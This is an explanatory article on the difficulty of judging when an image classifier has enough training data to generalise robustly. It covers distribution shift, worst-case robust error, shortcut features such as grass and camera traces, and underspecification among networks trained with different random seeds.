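# Why it is hard to tell when a vision model has had enough training data to generalise robustly

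## What "enough training data" means for a vision model

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions that use millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an image's pixel values into a score for every possible label. Engineers collect labelled photographs, and a training algorithm uses them to adjust the weights until the right label usually gets the highest score.

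How much training data is enough depends on where the vision model will be used. Classifying images similar to the training images is easier than classifying images from new places, with new cameras and in bad weather, and success at the easier task is weak evidence of success at the harder one. Engineers want to know before they release a model whether its training data were sufficient for the harder task. But the model's weights come with no description of what it has learned, so engineers have to judge from indirect evidence.

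### Training, testing and distribution shift

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes the usual training routine. Engineers split their labelled images at random into a training set and a validation set. They choose an architecture, which is the layout of the network before its weights are set. An optimiser then searches for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training set. The loss measures how far the network's scores are from the correct labels. Finally, the engineers check the error on the validation set and revise the architecture and settings by trial and error. Careful teams also hold out a test set, which they use only after making all these choices, to estimate how well the network does on new images.

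That estimate is meaningful because the split is random. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a random split makes the training images and the test images two samples from one distribution, that is, from a single mix of images and labels. A network that had only memorised its training images would do badly on the held-out ones, so a good score is evidence of learning. Researchers call this score in-distribution accuracy. It estimates how often the network will be right on further images from the same source, but the network may be less accurate on images from other sources.

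The images a network meets in use often come from a different source than its training images. Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the one the network meets in use, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on images from a different source or under changed conditions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sorts shifts partly by what stays the same. Under covariate shift, the images change but the correct label for any given image does not, as when photographs of cows on beaches replace photographs of cows in pastures. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the animals look the same, as when a classifier moves to a region with few camels. Under concept shift, the labelling rule changes, perhaps because a new client wants bison to count as cows. Zhao warns against using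 these names without checking that they apply, since calling something covariate shift assumes that the labelling rule has not changed.

Cows have become the stock example. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows how Clarifai, a commercial labelling service, labelled photographs of cows in different settings. It labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. A few pictures are weak evidence, and these don't show why the service failed. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021) uses a thought experiment based on them to illustrate one possible reason. Engineers train a network to tell cows from camels, using pictures in which most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels stand in deserts. The network learns to label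 green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", which works well on such pictures, but it then mislabels clear pictures of cows on sand. Grass is a shortcut feature in this example, meaning a property of the image that predicts the label in the training distribution but not in the conditions where people intend to use the network.

Beery and colleagues also measured how a change of place affects a network's accuracy. They used images from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, at 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from ten of the locations. The network's top label was wrong for 19.06% of images taken by the same ten cameras on other days, and for 41.04% of images from nine locations absent from training. Cropping each image to the animal cut the two errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the error at new locations was still more than double.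 The region was the same and the overall mix of species was similar, so the background, the lighting and the camera are the likelier causes.

That network is old, and current ones are far stronger. But *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), by the developers of an open-source detector for 31 classes, mostly UK mammals, cautions that the detector's strong held-out scores do not on their own show that it transfers to a new site, camera model or season. Training on a very broad collection of images does not remove the question either. Zhao grants that it often helps, but the conditions of use still differ from the training mixture.

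### Robust generalisation over a stated family

Robust generalisation means keeping error low on every distribution in a stated family, and not only on the training distribution. Call the family Q. For a network f and a distribution D, let err_D(f) be the share of images from D that f mislabels. Arjovsky's measure, in this notation, is the worst case:

robust error of f over Q = the largest err_D(f) for any D in Q

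Arjovsky's family for the cow classifier includes every mix of photographs of cows and camels on grass or on beaches. Suppose that 90% of the training cows are on grass and 90% of the training camels are on beaches. A network that classifies by background alone has an error of 10% on the training distribution. If the proportions are reversed, its error is 90%. The family also includes the mix in which every cow is on a beach and every camel is on grass, so the network's robust error is 100%. A network that recognises the animals by their shape, wherever they stand, has a robust error near zero.

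The robust error uses the worst case rather than an average because an average depends on how likely each set of conditions is. Arjovsky accepts that an average would make sense if we knew those likelihoods, but doubts that we often know them in a form we can compute with. He also concedes that the hardest conditions in Q dominate the measure. If Q includes photographs in fog so thick that nobody could tell a cow from a camel, every network scores badly, and the robust error no longer separates good networks from poor ones.

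The choice of Q therefore matters a great deal. Zhao explains that a family that is too large includes arbitrary labels, which makes the goal impossible, while one that is too narrow may omit the shift that occurs in practice. In applied work, the members might be particular hospitals, regions, time periods or groups of users. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) uses the same kind of measure and counts experimental settings and sub-populations among the possible members. Naming a family is also easier than collecting images from all of it. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) adopts the worst-case formulation and adds that training can rarely account for every possible environment.

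### When n images are enough

Learning theory already has an exact notion of enough data for the case without any shift. It goes by the name of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, and it sets two tolerances: ε, the largest acceptable error, and δ, the largest acceptable chance of ending up with a worse error than that because the training sample was unlucky. The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) give a simple case. If the learner chooses among a finite number |C| of candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, then a sufficient number of examples m is

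m ≥ (1/ε) × ln(|C|/δ)

With a million candidate rules, an ε of 1% and a δ of 5%, that comes to about 1,700 examples. The distribution does not appear in the formula because the result holds for any distribution, but the training and test examples must both come from the same one, so the result does not cover distribution shift.

Theorists have loosened this set-up in two directions. *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (2023) works with a version in which a single sample size must serve every distribution in a stated family, although training and test examples still come from the same member of it. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) lets the labelled training examples come from a source distribution while the error counts on a different, target distribution. A definition of sufficient data for a vision model needs both the family and the separate source.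 Let P be the training distribution and f the network that training produces from n images out of P. Then n is sufficient for Q if

Pr[ err_D(f) ≤ ε for every D in Q ] ≥ 1 − δ

This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained network's error is at most ε on every distribution in Q. The probability is over the random draw of n images from P and the random choices made during training, such as the initial weights.

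"Enough" therefore has a meaning only once Q is specified. The same collection of cow and camel photographs can be ample if Q contains only similar photographs, but inadequate if Q also contains photographs of these animals on beaches.

For some families, no n is enough. Zhao gives a short proof, which the cow classifier illustrates. Suppose P never produces a beach photograph and Q includes a distribution that does. Two possible worlds could agree on the label of every picture P can produce but disagree on every beach picture, so that a beach picture labelled "cow" in one is labelled "camel" in the other. Training data from the two worlds look identical, so the training procedure cannot respond differently to them. Any label the network gives a beach picture is wrong in at least one of the worlds, and a million more pasture photographs would not help. People can rule out the second world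 because they know that a cow on sand is still a cow, but that is an assumption they bring to the problem, not something the photographs contain.

The number n also depends on where the images come from and how the model is trained. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a study of how vision models handle images altered to fool them, points to smaller, carefully curated datasets that yielded more robust models than datasets orders of magnitude larger. The number of images alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has had enough. One good network is not sufficient evidence either, because the definition concerns what n images would usually produce. A single training procedure can produce many networks that have equal held-out accuracy but behave differently on other kinds of images, which researchers call underspecification.

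### Two senses of "black box"

If people could see directly what a network had learned, they could check whether the cow classifier responds to grass. The usual explanation for why they cannot is that the network is a "black box", a phrase with two meanings that are easily confused.

One meaning concerns access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as being able to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the network computes for an image), the gradients used in training, and the freedom to train the model further. A customer of an online labelling service has black-box access, which the company could change to white-box access by publishing the weights.

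The other meaning of "black box" concerns comprehension. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes proprietary functions from functions too complicated for any human to comprehend, and places deep networks mostly in the second group. A researcher can have every weight of a cow classifier and still be unable to tell whether it responds to grass. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Understanding AI from the Inside*: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". This second kind of black box makes it hard to judge whether the training data were sufficient.

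Looking through the training images does not reliably show what a network will learn from them. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) discusses adversarial training, in which engineers add deliberately altered images to the training set, and concludes that visual inspection of training data can miss important consequences for the network. People can easily spot grass behind cows once they think to look for it, but a network can also exploit patterns that are almost invisible to people.

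### The argument that nobody can know the data sufficed

From these definitions a sceptic can argue as follows.

1. Training images contain features that predict the label there but not elsewhere, and training may produce a network that relies on them.
2. Ordinary held-out accuracy does not separate a network that relies on such features from one that does not.
3. Robustness tests and mathematical guarantees cover only the shifts that they sample or assume.
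4. Neither probes of a network's behaviour nor methods of looking inside it settle which features it uses.

Therefore no observation now available establishes that the training data sufficed.

The conclusion is about what we can know, so it allows that the cow classifier may in fact work on every beach in the world. It also depends on Q being impractical to sample fully. If we could draw plenty of labelled images from every distribution in the family, we could measure a network's robust error directly, without knowing which features it used. For most uses of interest, the family is too large, or lies too far in the future, to sample this way.

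Most researchers accept that networks sometimes learn shortcut features, but they disagree about how heavily networks depend on them and whether more data would end this dependence. Geirhos and colleagues hold that shortcut features persist even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. Arjovsky points out that in the cow example, shape predicts the label perfectly and a green background only about 90% of the time, so unlimited data from a sufficiently broad source would favour shape. He attributes the dependence on shortcuts to limited data, especially in networks with more weights than training images.

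The claim about held-out accuracy is disputed in practice. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, in-distribution accuracy is not a reliable way to pick the network that will do best out of distribution, but they acknowledge that other published work suggests the contrary. The proof about unseen beaches makes the limit on tests and guarantees hard to dispute on logical grounds, though people can reasonably disagree about how closely the shifts in a given test resemble the ones a network will encounter.

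The claim about looking inside the network is the one that new results are most likely to change. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network computes from its internal values, is an active field, and Barez and colleagues treat its ability to deliver complete understanding as an open question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists conceptual and practical improvements that the methods still need. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that the field has no accepted metrics for whether an explanation is complete or faithful to the network. None of the three works rules out a better method that could reveal whether a cow classifier depends on grass.

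## Shortcut features and human-like features

The sceptic's first premise concerns shortcut features, but whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the family Q as well as on the training images. For example, grass is a good clue to cows if a farmer's camera only ever points at pasture.

### Four levels of decision rule

A decision rule is any way of assigning a label to every possible image, and every classifier implements one. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested levels, which they illustrate with the task of telling drawings of stars from drawings of moons.

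1. All possible rules. Many are useless, such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, since both shapes contain white pixels.
2. Rules that fit the training images. Some of these depend on accidents of those particular images and fail on held-out ones, which is overfitting.
3. Rules that also succeed on held-out images from the same source. Shortcuts get this far but fail when conditions change.
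4. The intended solution, which goes on working under the changed conditions.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore pass the ordinary held-out test by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, and nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the right answer. The network learned to use location, and when they placed the shapes without regard to class, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. The shortcut also depended on the network's layout, since a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have used it.

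The notation for robust error allows a more exact definition. Take a feature that points to a label by itself, as grass points to "cow", and let ρ_D be the share of images from a distribution D for which it points to the right one. The feature is a shortcut for training distribution P and family Q if

ρ_P is well above chance, but ρ_D is no better than chance for at least one D in Q

By this definition, grass becomes a shortcut once Q includes a set of photographs in which the cows stand on beaches.

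### "Shortcut", "spurious", "non-robust" and "not human-like"

Researchers have several terms for features they don't want a network to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes "spurious" and "shortcut" as largely synonymous, except that "spurious" more often refers to an accident of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to a feature that a model easily comes to rely on.

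In statistics, "spurious" has a narrower meaning. A correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other, and it comes from chance or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, yet brightness would predict the tide reasonably well. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they examined on the subject, only 12 used a causal definition. Far more used the term for correlations that fail to generalise (126) or are irrelevant to the task (104). Papers also used it for harmful correlations (80) and for correlations that a person would not use (53). Some used it in more than one of these senses.

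A non-robust feature stops predicting the label when the pixels change in a way too small for people to notice. "Not human-like" means only that people do not use the feature to recognise the object. The four descriptions often apply to the same feature, but in some hard cases only some of them do.

A grassy background really does help identify a cow, but it is spurious in the statistical sense because replacing the pasture with sand would not turn the cow into a camel. Grass is a shortcut only if Q includes cows in other places, and no invisible change to the pixels turns a pasture into a beach. People also use the background as a hint. Geirhos and colleagues report that people react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, although missing surroundings affect people's answers much less than a network's. They also mention a network that apparently treated the background as the object,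 labelling a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

In a worse case, discussed by Bell and Wang, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from American hospitals. The network learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, in a slightly different position at each hospital. Geirhos and colleagues explain that the network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, and because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, it could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital alone. It performed surprisingly poorly on X-rays from hospitals that were not in its training data.

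Moving the token would not affect anyone's lungs, and no doctor would diagnose pneumonia from it, so it is both spurious and not human-like. It is also a shortcut if Q includes a new hospital. It is not clearly non-robust, because it is large enough to see. If Q contained only the original hospitals, and their habits and patients never changed, the token would generalise. There would still be reason to object to using it, because a patient's result would depend partly on which building they were in.

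The last hard case is a predictive pattern that people cannot see. Geirhos and colleagues note that networks can use high-frequency patterns, fine details that vary over a few pixels. Suppose one such pattern comes from the coats of cows. The cow causes the pattern, so the correlation is not spurious, and the pattern goes wherever the cow goes. It need not be a shortcut if Q contains only sharp, unaltered photographs. But a tiny change to the pixels might erase it. It can become a shortcut if Q also includes blurred photographs or images that somebody has altered to fool the network.

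Of the four descriptions, only "shortcut" refers to Q, so it is the one that bears directly on whether the training data were sufficient.

### Why training favours some features over others

In Arjovsky's cow example, shape predicts the label better than grass does. Hermann and colleagues tested whether training settles on the more predictive feature, as one might expect, by separating two properties of a feature. Its predictivity (ρ_P in the notation above) is how reliably it indicates the training labels, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

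Researchers built artificial data in which they could set how informative a feature is separately from how available it is to the model. Each example starts from two numbers, a core feature and a potential shortcut, and the sign of each number points to one of two labels. The core feature's sign is right 90% of the time, and the shortcut's is right at a rate the researchers choose, up to 90%. They multiply each number by its own random 100-dimensional vector and add the two results to make the input. Multiplying the shortcut's part by a larger factor makes it more available but no more informative.

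Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 such examples, then tested them on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features to measure how closely they followed each one. In many of these combinations, the features pointed to different labels. Even the statistically best classifier uses the shortcut to some extent, because the shortcut carries some information about the label. The researchers therefore subtracted that classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's, and called the difference shortcut bias.

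When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they could rely more on it even if it was the worse predictor. In one setting that produced a bias, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature.

The bias depends on the kind of network. Linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, had relatively little of it. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create it, and deeper networks had more. Hermann and colleagues also give a mathematical account in which the bias is absent from linear networks but present in networks of ReLUs, a common nonlinear unit that outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. This account covers only two-layer networks and uses several approximations.

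The effect also appeared in simple pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape represented one feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, was biased towards the feature represented by the larger shape, even when that feature was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than animals do, so size may be part of the reason that networks learn to rely on grass.

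In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a result about the order in which a network learns its features. The network is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual kind of training algorithm, which works through the examples in small batches. Each example is a list of d entries, each either +1 or −1. The true label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining entries are noise.

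In the proof, the weights on the third entry soon start to grow exponentially. The weights that would compute XOR also grow, but they start far behind, and before long the network's answers depend entirely on the shortcut. By then it labels nearly all the examples correctly and by a wide margin. The loss on those examples is small, so further updates to the weights are small too, and the XOR weights almost stop growing. As d increases, the trained network's accuracy tends to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and to 0% on the exceptions. This happens with roughly the amount of data that would be enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. In one version of the result, the network is trained on far more data than that and still does not learn XOR.

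The theorem applies only to a network with two layers of weights and ReLU units, trained on fresh examples in every batch, with the learning rate, width, batch size and initial weights within stated ranges. Its most important assumption is that exceptions become rarer as d grows, with λ far below 1/log d. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with d = 100, a network could eventually learn XOR if exceptions were common enough, although some of its units still followed the shortcut.

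The theorem applies to lists of independent +1s and −1s, not photographs, so it can't be used to calculate how many pictures of cows on beaches a real classifier needs, but it does give a reason to count those pictures separately. Arjovsky's hope that enough data from a broad source would favour shape is more plausible if exceptions make up a steady share of the data than if they are vanishingly rare.

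### Camera traces in vision encoders

The stars, circles and XOR data are all artificial, but there is also evidence from widely used networks, which comes from studies of encoders. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use to label the image or find similar ones. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether the output of 47 encoders contains information about how a photograph was taken and processed.

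In one test, researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the manufacturer of the camera behind each Flickr photograph from the encoder's output. A photograph's subject might hint at the manufacturer, so they masked the central 95% of each image, which was enough to stop the encoders from recognising objects. They also used different photographers for the training and test sets. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11.11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained to match images with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP, and more than 30% of the time with some of them.

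*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) attributes this information to people photographing different subjects with different equipment and settings. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A network can then use faint traces of the lens or the file format as clues to the subject.

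To test the explanation, the researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They recompressed a chosen share of each class's images with that class's setting and the rest with random settings. Then they trained ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, on several versions of the collection. The stronger the link between compression and class, the more information about compression the network's output contained, and the more compression interfered with object recognition. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images recompressed in the same way as the training images, as expected if the networks used compression as a shortcut. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not manipulated.

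They found a similar pattern with real camera data. From the captioned web images, they drew three sets of 6.4 million images each, with weaker, ordinary and stronger links between camera settings and topics. Networks trained on the set with the strongest links were consistently more prone to interference from the type of camera.

Ordinary training also leaves traces of image compression in a model's features. The table gives Stojnić and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 trained on the unmodified ImageNet dataset, with and without two countermeasures. The first blurs training images, alters their colours and converts some to greyscale. The second adds a layer after training that removes information about compression. The chance levels are calculated from the number of options.

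| What a linear classifier predicts from the network's output | Chance | Ordinary training | Both countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (6 options) | 16.7% | 37.3% | 24.7% |
| Amount of resizing (3 options) | 33.3% | 63.4% | 46.9% |
| Camera manufacturer (9 options) | 11.1% | 23.8% | 18.9% |
| Aperture (17 options) | 5.9% | 11.9% | 10.5% |

A classifier can recover information that has no effect on how the network recognises objects, so these figures alone do not establish a shortcut. Stojnić and colleagues also measured how much the traces interfere with recognition. They labelled each test image by finding its nearest neighbours in the network's output. In one condition, images of the right class shared the test image's compression setting, and in the other, images of the wrong classes did. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two conditions. A similar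 test of camera type, in which the task was to find another photograph of the same object, gave a difference of 3.5 points. The traces therefore have only a small effect on this network's results.

Altering the training images this way also raised the network's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Removing the camera traces may not be the cause, because blurring and greyscale also remove other fine detail and colour that a network could rely on.

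### Why human-likeness might be the standard

A camera trace is clearly a feature that people do not use. Many discussions of robustness assume that this alone counts against it, and that a network should recognise a cow as people do, for instance by its overall shape.

A good argument for this standard is that people decide what the labels mean, so a network that used the same features in the same way would agree with the labels wherever people can apply them. People also cope well with the changes of place, weather and camera that most families Q contain. Asking for human-like features also supplies the outside assumption that the proof about unseen beaches requires.

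But a feature can be reliable even if people don't use it. The invisible coat pattern would be an example if it stayed reliable across Q. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that in medicine we may want a network to outperform people, which could require evidence that people overlook. A feature's value also depends on the task. Stojnić and colleagues found that their networks that were most sensitive to compression were better at telling generated images from real photographs, a task for which fine pixel detail is relevant.

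It is also hard to say what "human-like" requires. Bell and Wang object that the standard assumes a complete account of human vision, which nobody has. Most participants in psychology experiments come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and some key findings about visual perception differed substantially when researchers repeated the experiments elsewhere. Bell and Wang add that a brain and a computer cannot work identically, so any claim that they work alike depends on how detailed the comparison is.

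Human-likeness is therefore more useful as evidence than as a definition of success. If we learned that a cow classifier relied on the animal's overall shape, we would have good reason to expect it to work on beaches, because shape works there for people. If it relied on a feature people don't use, we wouldn't know whether it would fail until we found out how that feature behaves across Q, and we would have no human experience to guide us.

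### The comparison with human drivers

A driving examiner watches a candidate drive for a short time, usually on nearby roads and in that day's weather, but the licence also covers snow, darkness and cities the candidate has never visited. Nobody inspects the candidate's brain, which is a black box too, so it can seem a double standard to accept a short test of behaviour from a person and demand more from a network.

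Driving examiners assume that candidates see much as they do. Candidates have similar eyes and brains, and had been recognising people, animals and vehicles for many years before their first driving lesson. Examiners know from long experience of other people that a candidate can see a pedestrian in an unusual coat, or a cow on a road through sand dunes, so they do not have to check. The test can concentrate on what differs between candidates, such as their control of the car and their knowledge of the rules.

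Even with this assumption, examinations of people can mislead. Geirhos and colleagues describe a student who learns a history chapter by rote and outscores a classmate who understands it better, because the examination tests only facts. A learner driver could similarly memorise the local test routes, but would still recognise a child in the road on an unfamiliar street. A network that passed the same test might have been detecting pedestrians partly by the crossings they stood on, and the examiner could not rule this out from experience with people.

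Differences in perception between societies weaken the assumption a little, and licensing authorities commonly check eyesight because it varies. But any two people applying for a licence probably have far more in common in how they see than either has with a network trained on labelled photographs.

The reply is compatible with trusting a network without looking inside it. The examiner has a justified reason to extend a result from tested conditions to untested ones, and engineers need an equivalent reason. Knowing which features the network uses could provide one. A long record of the network's performance across the conditions in Q could also provide one, but that record would not automatically apply to a retrained version, which might have the same test accuracy and rely on different features.

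## Why equal test accuracy does not show what was learned

In the notation for robust error, a training procedure is underspecified if it can return two networks, f and g, with nearly equal err_P but very different err_D for some distribution D in Q. The ordinary test gives engineers no reason to prefer either network, so arbitrary details of training determine which one they get.

Overfitting is a different fault, because the ordinary test catches it. Networks from an underspecified procedure all pass that test.

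A mismatch between training and use is a different problem from underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the mismatch with a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that the photographs did not contain. The most accurate rule for those photographs has to use the ink, so we would expect every well-trained network to share the fault. In an underspecified problem, a rule without the shortcut would score just as well on data from the training source, but training does not guarantee that the network will learn it.

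D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the length of an infection in days. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten-day infections gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with five-day infections. Early case counts therefore can't distinguish these two epidemics, which later diverge. The researchers generated the data from the same model they were fitting, and still found equally good fits whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

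### A worked example with cows

The accuracies of two rules can differ by at most the share of images they label differently. If the rules almost always agree on images from the training source, their scores on test images from that source are almost equal, however much they disagree on other images.

Suppose engineers have 10,000 training pictures and 2,000 test pictures of cows, from a source where 0.05% of cow pictures show no grass. No camel in the collection stands on grass. A model that follows the rule "cow" labels each picture by the animal in it and is always right. A model that follows the rule "grass" labels a picture "cow" whenever it shows grass, so it is wrong only about cows without grass.

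The training set contains about five cows standing off grass. A large network can get a perfect training score by following the grass rule and memorising those five pictures as exceptions. The test set contains one such cow on average, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − 0.0005)^2000, or about 37%, in which case the two rules get the same test score. On average, their scores differ by 0.05 percentage points on the test cows, but they differ by 50 points where half the cows stand off grass.

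The table repeats the calculation for sources in which cows without grass are more common.

| Cow pictures without grass | Expected in 10,000 training pictures | Expected in 2,000 test pictures | Chance of none in the test set | Average gap between the rules on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5 | 1 | 37% | 0.05 points |
| 0.5% | 50 | 10 | 0.004% | 0.5 points |
| 5% | 500 | 100 | practically zero | 5 points |

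At 0.5%, the test set almost certainly contains some of the revealing pictures, but their effect on the overall score can be too small to notice. If blur and bad lighting cause errors on 2% of the test cows, a network makes about 40 such errors, give or take six, so ten more from the grass rule would not stand out. An engineer who sorted the test pictures by background would notice them at once, because the grass rule gets all ten wrong.

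When 5% of the test cows stand off grass, the grass rule causes about 100 extra errors. An engineer could easily see this by comparing the network with one that avoids those errors. Without that comparison, the engineer sees only an accuracy of about 93% and may attribute the errors to the blur. Partial reliance on grass is harder to spot. A network that recognised 80% of the cows off grass would lose only one percentage point of accuracy on this test, but ten points on a test where half the cows stand off grass.

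The number of exceptions also affects what the network learns, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) cites work that attributes reliance on shortcuts partly to a bias against memorisation in networks with more weights than training examples. A network that uses grass to identify cows has very little to memorise if there are only five exceptions. With 500 exceptions, it must memorise much more, and learning to recognise cows may become the easier solution.

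### Networks that differ only in their random seed

The random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, including the order of the images. Engineers can change the seed and train again to get another network from the same procedure.

D'Amour and colleagues did this 50 times with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also made 30 versions of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection, JFT-300M. All 30 started from the same pretrained weights and differed in the seed and the initial weights for the final training on ImageNet. They then ran stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. One was ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur to the ordinary test images. They used the highest of its five strengths. Another was ObjectNet, which contains new photographs of familiar kinds of object in unusual settings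 and positions.

The table gives the average accuracy in each group, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 networks) | BiT (30 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
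| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, two of the ResNet-50s picked at random would typically differ by nearly three points on pixelated images, but by about a tenth of a point on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images also did not predict which networks would be most accurate on corrupted images. The correlations were weak, and all their 95% confidence intervals included zero.

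On ObjectNet, the spread was much smaller. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether chance could explain it by comparing it with the spread expected if errors fell on the networks at random. The observed spread was larger (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and p < 0.001 for BiT). On ordinary ImageNet images, they found no such excess.

These differences between seeds are small compared with the drops in accuracy that all the networks share. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50s' accuracy by about 56 points on average. We cannot work out by changing the seed how much of that drop comes from a shortcut that every network learned and how much from detail that the pixelation destroyed. D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator, because a few retrainings produce only some of the networks that a training procedure could return.

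They found a similar pattern in a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions with different initial weights for the final stage of training, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities differed clearly on the new one.

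The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten versions of a network for classifying skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. Chance could easily explain the variation for three of the four types examined. For the other, type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour, the p-value was 0.03, which is modest evidence when a study looks at several groups. D'Amour and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

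In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) ran a larger check, training 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet. A finite test set exaggerates the differences between networks, because some happen to do well on those particular images. Jordan corrected for this and estimated how much accuracy would vary over the whole distribution the images were drawn from. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points for ordinary ImageNet and 0.257 for ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings. Among 50 networks, we should therefore expect to find two that differ by more than a percentage point on drawings.

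Jordan also tested whether picking the best-scoring random seed helps, using 60,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The quarter of networks that scored highest on one half of the test images beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half. For fully trained networks like these, a slightly higher test score is therefore mostly luck, even on images from the same source as the training data, and is a poor reason to expect better results under other conditions.

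### Choosing among equally accurate networks

Teney and colleagues propose a formal measure of underspecification. Let H be the set of networks an architecture can produce, one for each setting of its weights. Let H′ be the largest subset of H that meets three conditions:

- each network's average loss on the training images is below a small threshold
- each network's average loss on the validation images is below a small threshold
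- any two of the networks give different labels to almost every image from a stated out-of-distribution source

The degree of underspecification is then

volume of H′ / volume of H

The last condition is too strict if taken literally. The definition covers tasks with two labels, so if f disagrees with g almost everywhere and g disagrees with h almost everywhere, then f and h must almost always agree. Requiring substantial disagreement makes more sense. In practice, Teney and colleagues use the number of different networks they can train successfully as a sign of how underspecified the problem is, rather than computing the volumes.

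Every network in H′ passes validation, so we can't use validation accuracy to identify which will work in new conditions. Teney and colleagues therefore argue that choosing between them requires further assumptions, such as that labels refer to the shapes of objects. Labelled images from the new conditions would also help.

One method for finding the alternative solutions that ordinary training misses is to train several networks together and penalise them for responding to the same small changes in an image. A second penalty encourages them to respond to changes that occur in natural images. Without it, each network could satisfy the first penalty by relying on a different isolated pixel.

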